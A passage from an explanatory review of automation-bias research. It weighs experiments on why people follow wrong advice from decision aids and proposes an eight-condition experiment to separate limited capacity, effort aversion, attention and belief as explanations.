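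Across all participants, those who visited more detailed pages chose better, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job. The warning led to more page visits but not to better choices. Even if visiting more pages did improve choices, seven more pages would have added only about a quarter of a suitable applicant. The difference in the first job was about that large, but an experiment with some 30 people per group could not reliably detect it. Every group also chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement.

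Some of the extra checking may have been in the wrong place, since a warning can lead people to open more pages without making clear which page matters. For the first job, people who had read the warning spent an average of 121 seconds on the profiles, where the mistakes were visible, compared with 234 seconds in the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent on this job, however, so the gap may be due to chance.

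The experiment comes close to a single-task condition, but participants had at most ten minutes for each job. Kupfer and colleagues also removed four people who had worked unusually fast and who may have been among those who checked least. In the chatbot experiments, participants were offered a bonus for accuracy together with feedback, so the separate effect of the bonus is unclear.

### Putting the contradicting reading in front of people

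Checking is easiest when the contradicting information is already beside the advice, so people do not have to look for it. Skitka came close to this with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine airliner and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students had to decide which engine to shut down.

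Each student made this choice 18 times. Each scenario stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were, with three levels for each, and whether the nearest airport was close or far. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students had no overall preference for the computer. They mostly chose whichever source was more reliable.

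Individual averages formed two peaks, at −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took as a sign that some students systematically preferred the gauges and others the computer. But the peaks could also come from students who used the evidence well and showed a preference only when the two sources were equally reliable, as they were in six of the 18 choices. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and always chose the computer when the two were equal, would score 6 ÷ 18, or +0.33. A student who always chose the gauges in those six cases would score −0.33.

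In another scenario, 69 students imagined driving home at night when the car's computer and its gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. For half of them the computer advised stopping, and for the other half the gauges did. The average was −0.01, so again the students showed no general preference for the computer.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at other information, not because they look at it and discount it. This fits both effort aversion and the attention argument, and it counts against the idea that people give more weight to an automated recommendation than to a gauge reading. The distance to the airport made no difference either. This would be expected if the stakes mainly affect whether people bother to check, because here there was nothing left to check.

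The scenarios leave out most of what makes real aids persuasive. None of the students had worked with the computer for an hour and found it right every time. They also read exactly how reliable each source was, whereas a doctor rarely knows this about an alert. And they read that the gauges disagreed, while someone watching a crowded panel would have to notice the conflict themselves.

The prescribing experiment suggests that showing people the information may not be enough to prevent errors when it takes work to interpret. Of the students who opened the entry that contradicted a false alert, 46% still followed the alert. A student has to compare the entry with the patient's conditions, test results and other medicines, and may reasonably doubt their own reading.

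So designers could make checking easier in two ways, which may not have the same effect. They could make the information easier to find, for example by showing the relevant passage next to the alert, or easier to understand, for example by marking which of the patient's conditions matters. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* recommends presenting only the relevant information, at the point where the prescriber needs it, but the experiment did not test that design.

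### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary the work of finding information separately from the work of understanding it, in people who are rested and set their own pace. Participants could diagnose faults in a simulated machine with an aid that is usually right. Half would have only this task, and half would also have to track a moving target. Within each group, half the participants would need only one reading to tell whether the aid was right, and the others would have to compare five. Half the participants in each of these four conditions would have to click to open each reading, and the rest would see the readings automatically beside the aid's diagnosis, making eight combinations in all.

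The researchers would admit only people who had slept normally the night before, and would keep the session under an hour. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could leave sooner by skipping checks. Participants would know that the readings were always accurate and that the aid was wrong in about one case in 20. The aid would be right about 15 times before its first mistake. Some participants would get a false diagnosis and others a missed fault, because the results of Bahner and colleagues suggest that different factors can affect the two kinds of error.

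The software would record which readings people opened and for how long, and an eye tracker would record what they looked at. The simulation would stop immediately after the mistake, and after some correct diagnoses, so that the researchers could test what people remembered of the readings. On another day, the researchers would find the smallest payment each person would accept to make an extra check without the aid.

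The explanations make different predictions about the errors that the aid adds, compared with people who do the same task without it.

| Result | Limited capacity | Effort aversion | Attention | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, laborious check, readings not shown automatically | Few added errors | Many | Some or many | Many if people trust the aid |
| Effect of a second task | Large rise | Rise among people for whom checking was only just worthwhile | Rise | Little change |
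| Effect of one click instead of five readings, with one task | Little change, because errors are already rare | Large fall | Small fall | Little change among people with equal trust |
| Effect of showing the readings automatically, with one task | Little change | Large fall if a glance is enough, smaller if people still have to compare readings | Small fall | Fall if people trust the readings more than the aid |
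| What people remember after an error | Little, because they had no capacity to check | Little, because they skipped or skimmed the check | Little, even after a full check | The contradiction, if they saw it |
| People who want more money for an extra check | No more errors than others | More errors | No more errors than others | No more errors than others |

The predictions for attention are the least certain, because Parasuraman and Manzey leave open whether their model applies to decision aids when people have a single task. The predictions for belief are also uncertain, because belief could lead people to ignore the readings or to reject what they see, and only in the second case would they remember the contradiction. The researchers would therefore need to ask how reliable people thought the aid was. They would have to ask a separate group, stopped just before the mistake, because the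 question might make people suspicious.

Existing experiments come close to some of the eight combinations, but they differ in too many other ways for comparisons between them to replace one experiment that tests all eight. A dash marks a combination that none of the experiments described so far tested.

| Tasks | Check | Contradicting information | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
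| One | Easy | Person has to open it | – | – |
| One | Easy | In view | Skitka's written scenarios; flight simulations with monitoring only | No preference for the aid; few failures missed |
| One | Laborious | Person has to open it | Prescribing with a faulty aid | Many added errors of both kinds |
| One | Laborious | In view | Untimed puzzles with a chatbot | Accuracy 14 points lower with a faulty chatbot |
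| Several | Easy | Person has to open it | – | – |
| Several | Easy | In view | Simulated flight task with undergraduates | 65% of wrong directives followed |
| Several | Laborious | Person has to open it | Life-support simulation | 74% followed the wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 43% in a later one |
| Several | Laborious | In view | – | – |

"In view" describes very different arrangements in these experiments. In the flight task, students still had to look away from the joystick task to see the gauges, whereas the written scenarios put both sources in the same few lines of text. Any difference in the results could come from the extra tasks, the position of the information or the use of imaginary situations in one of the experiments.

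The complete experiment would need about 640 people, 80 in each combination, to have a good chance of detecting a fall in errors from 40% to 20% between any two combinations. Comparison groups without the aid would double that to nearly 1,300.

A smaller version of the study could give people one task, require them to open the information themselves, and vary only whether that takes one click or a laborious search. About 160 people with the aid, and as many without it, would be enough to detect the same fall. If added errors were rare with one click and common with the laborious search, belief alone could not explain them, provided that both groups trusted the aid equally. If added errors were just as common with one click, they would be hard to explain by effort aversion, unless people found even one click too much effort for a benefit in one case in 20.
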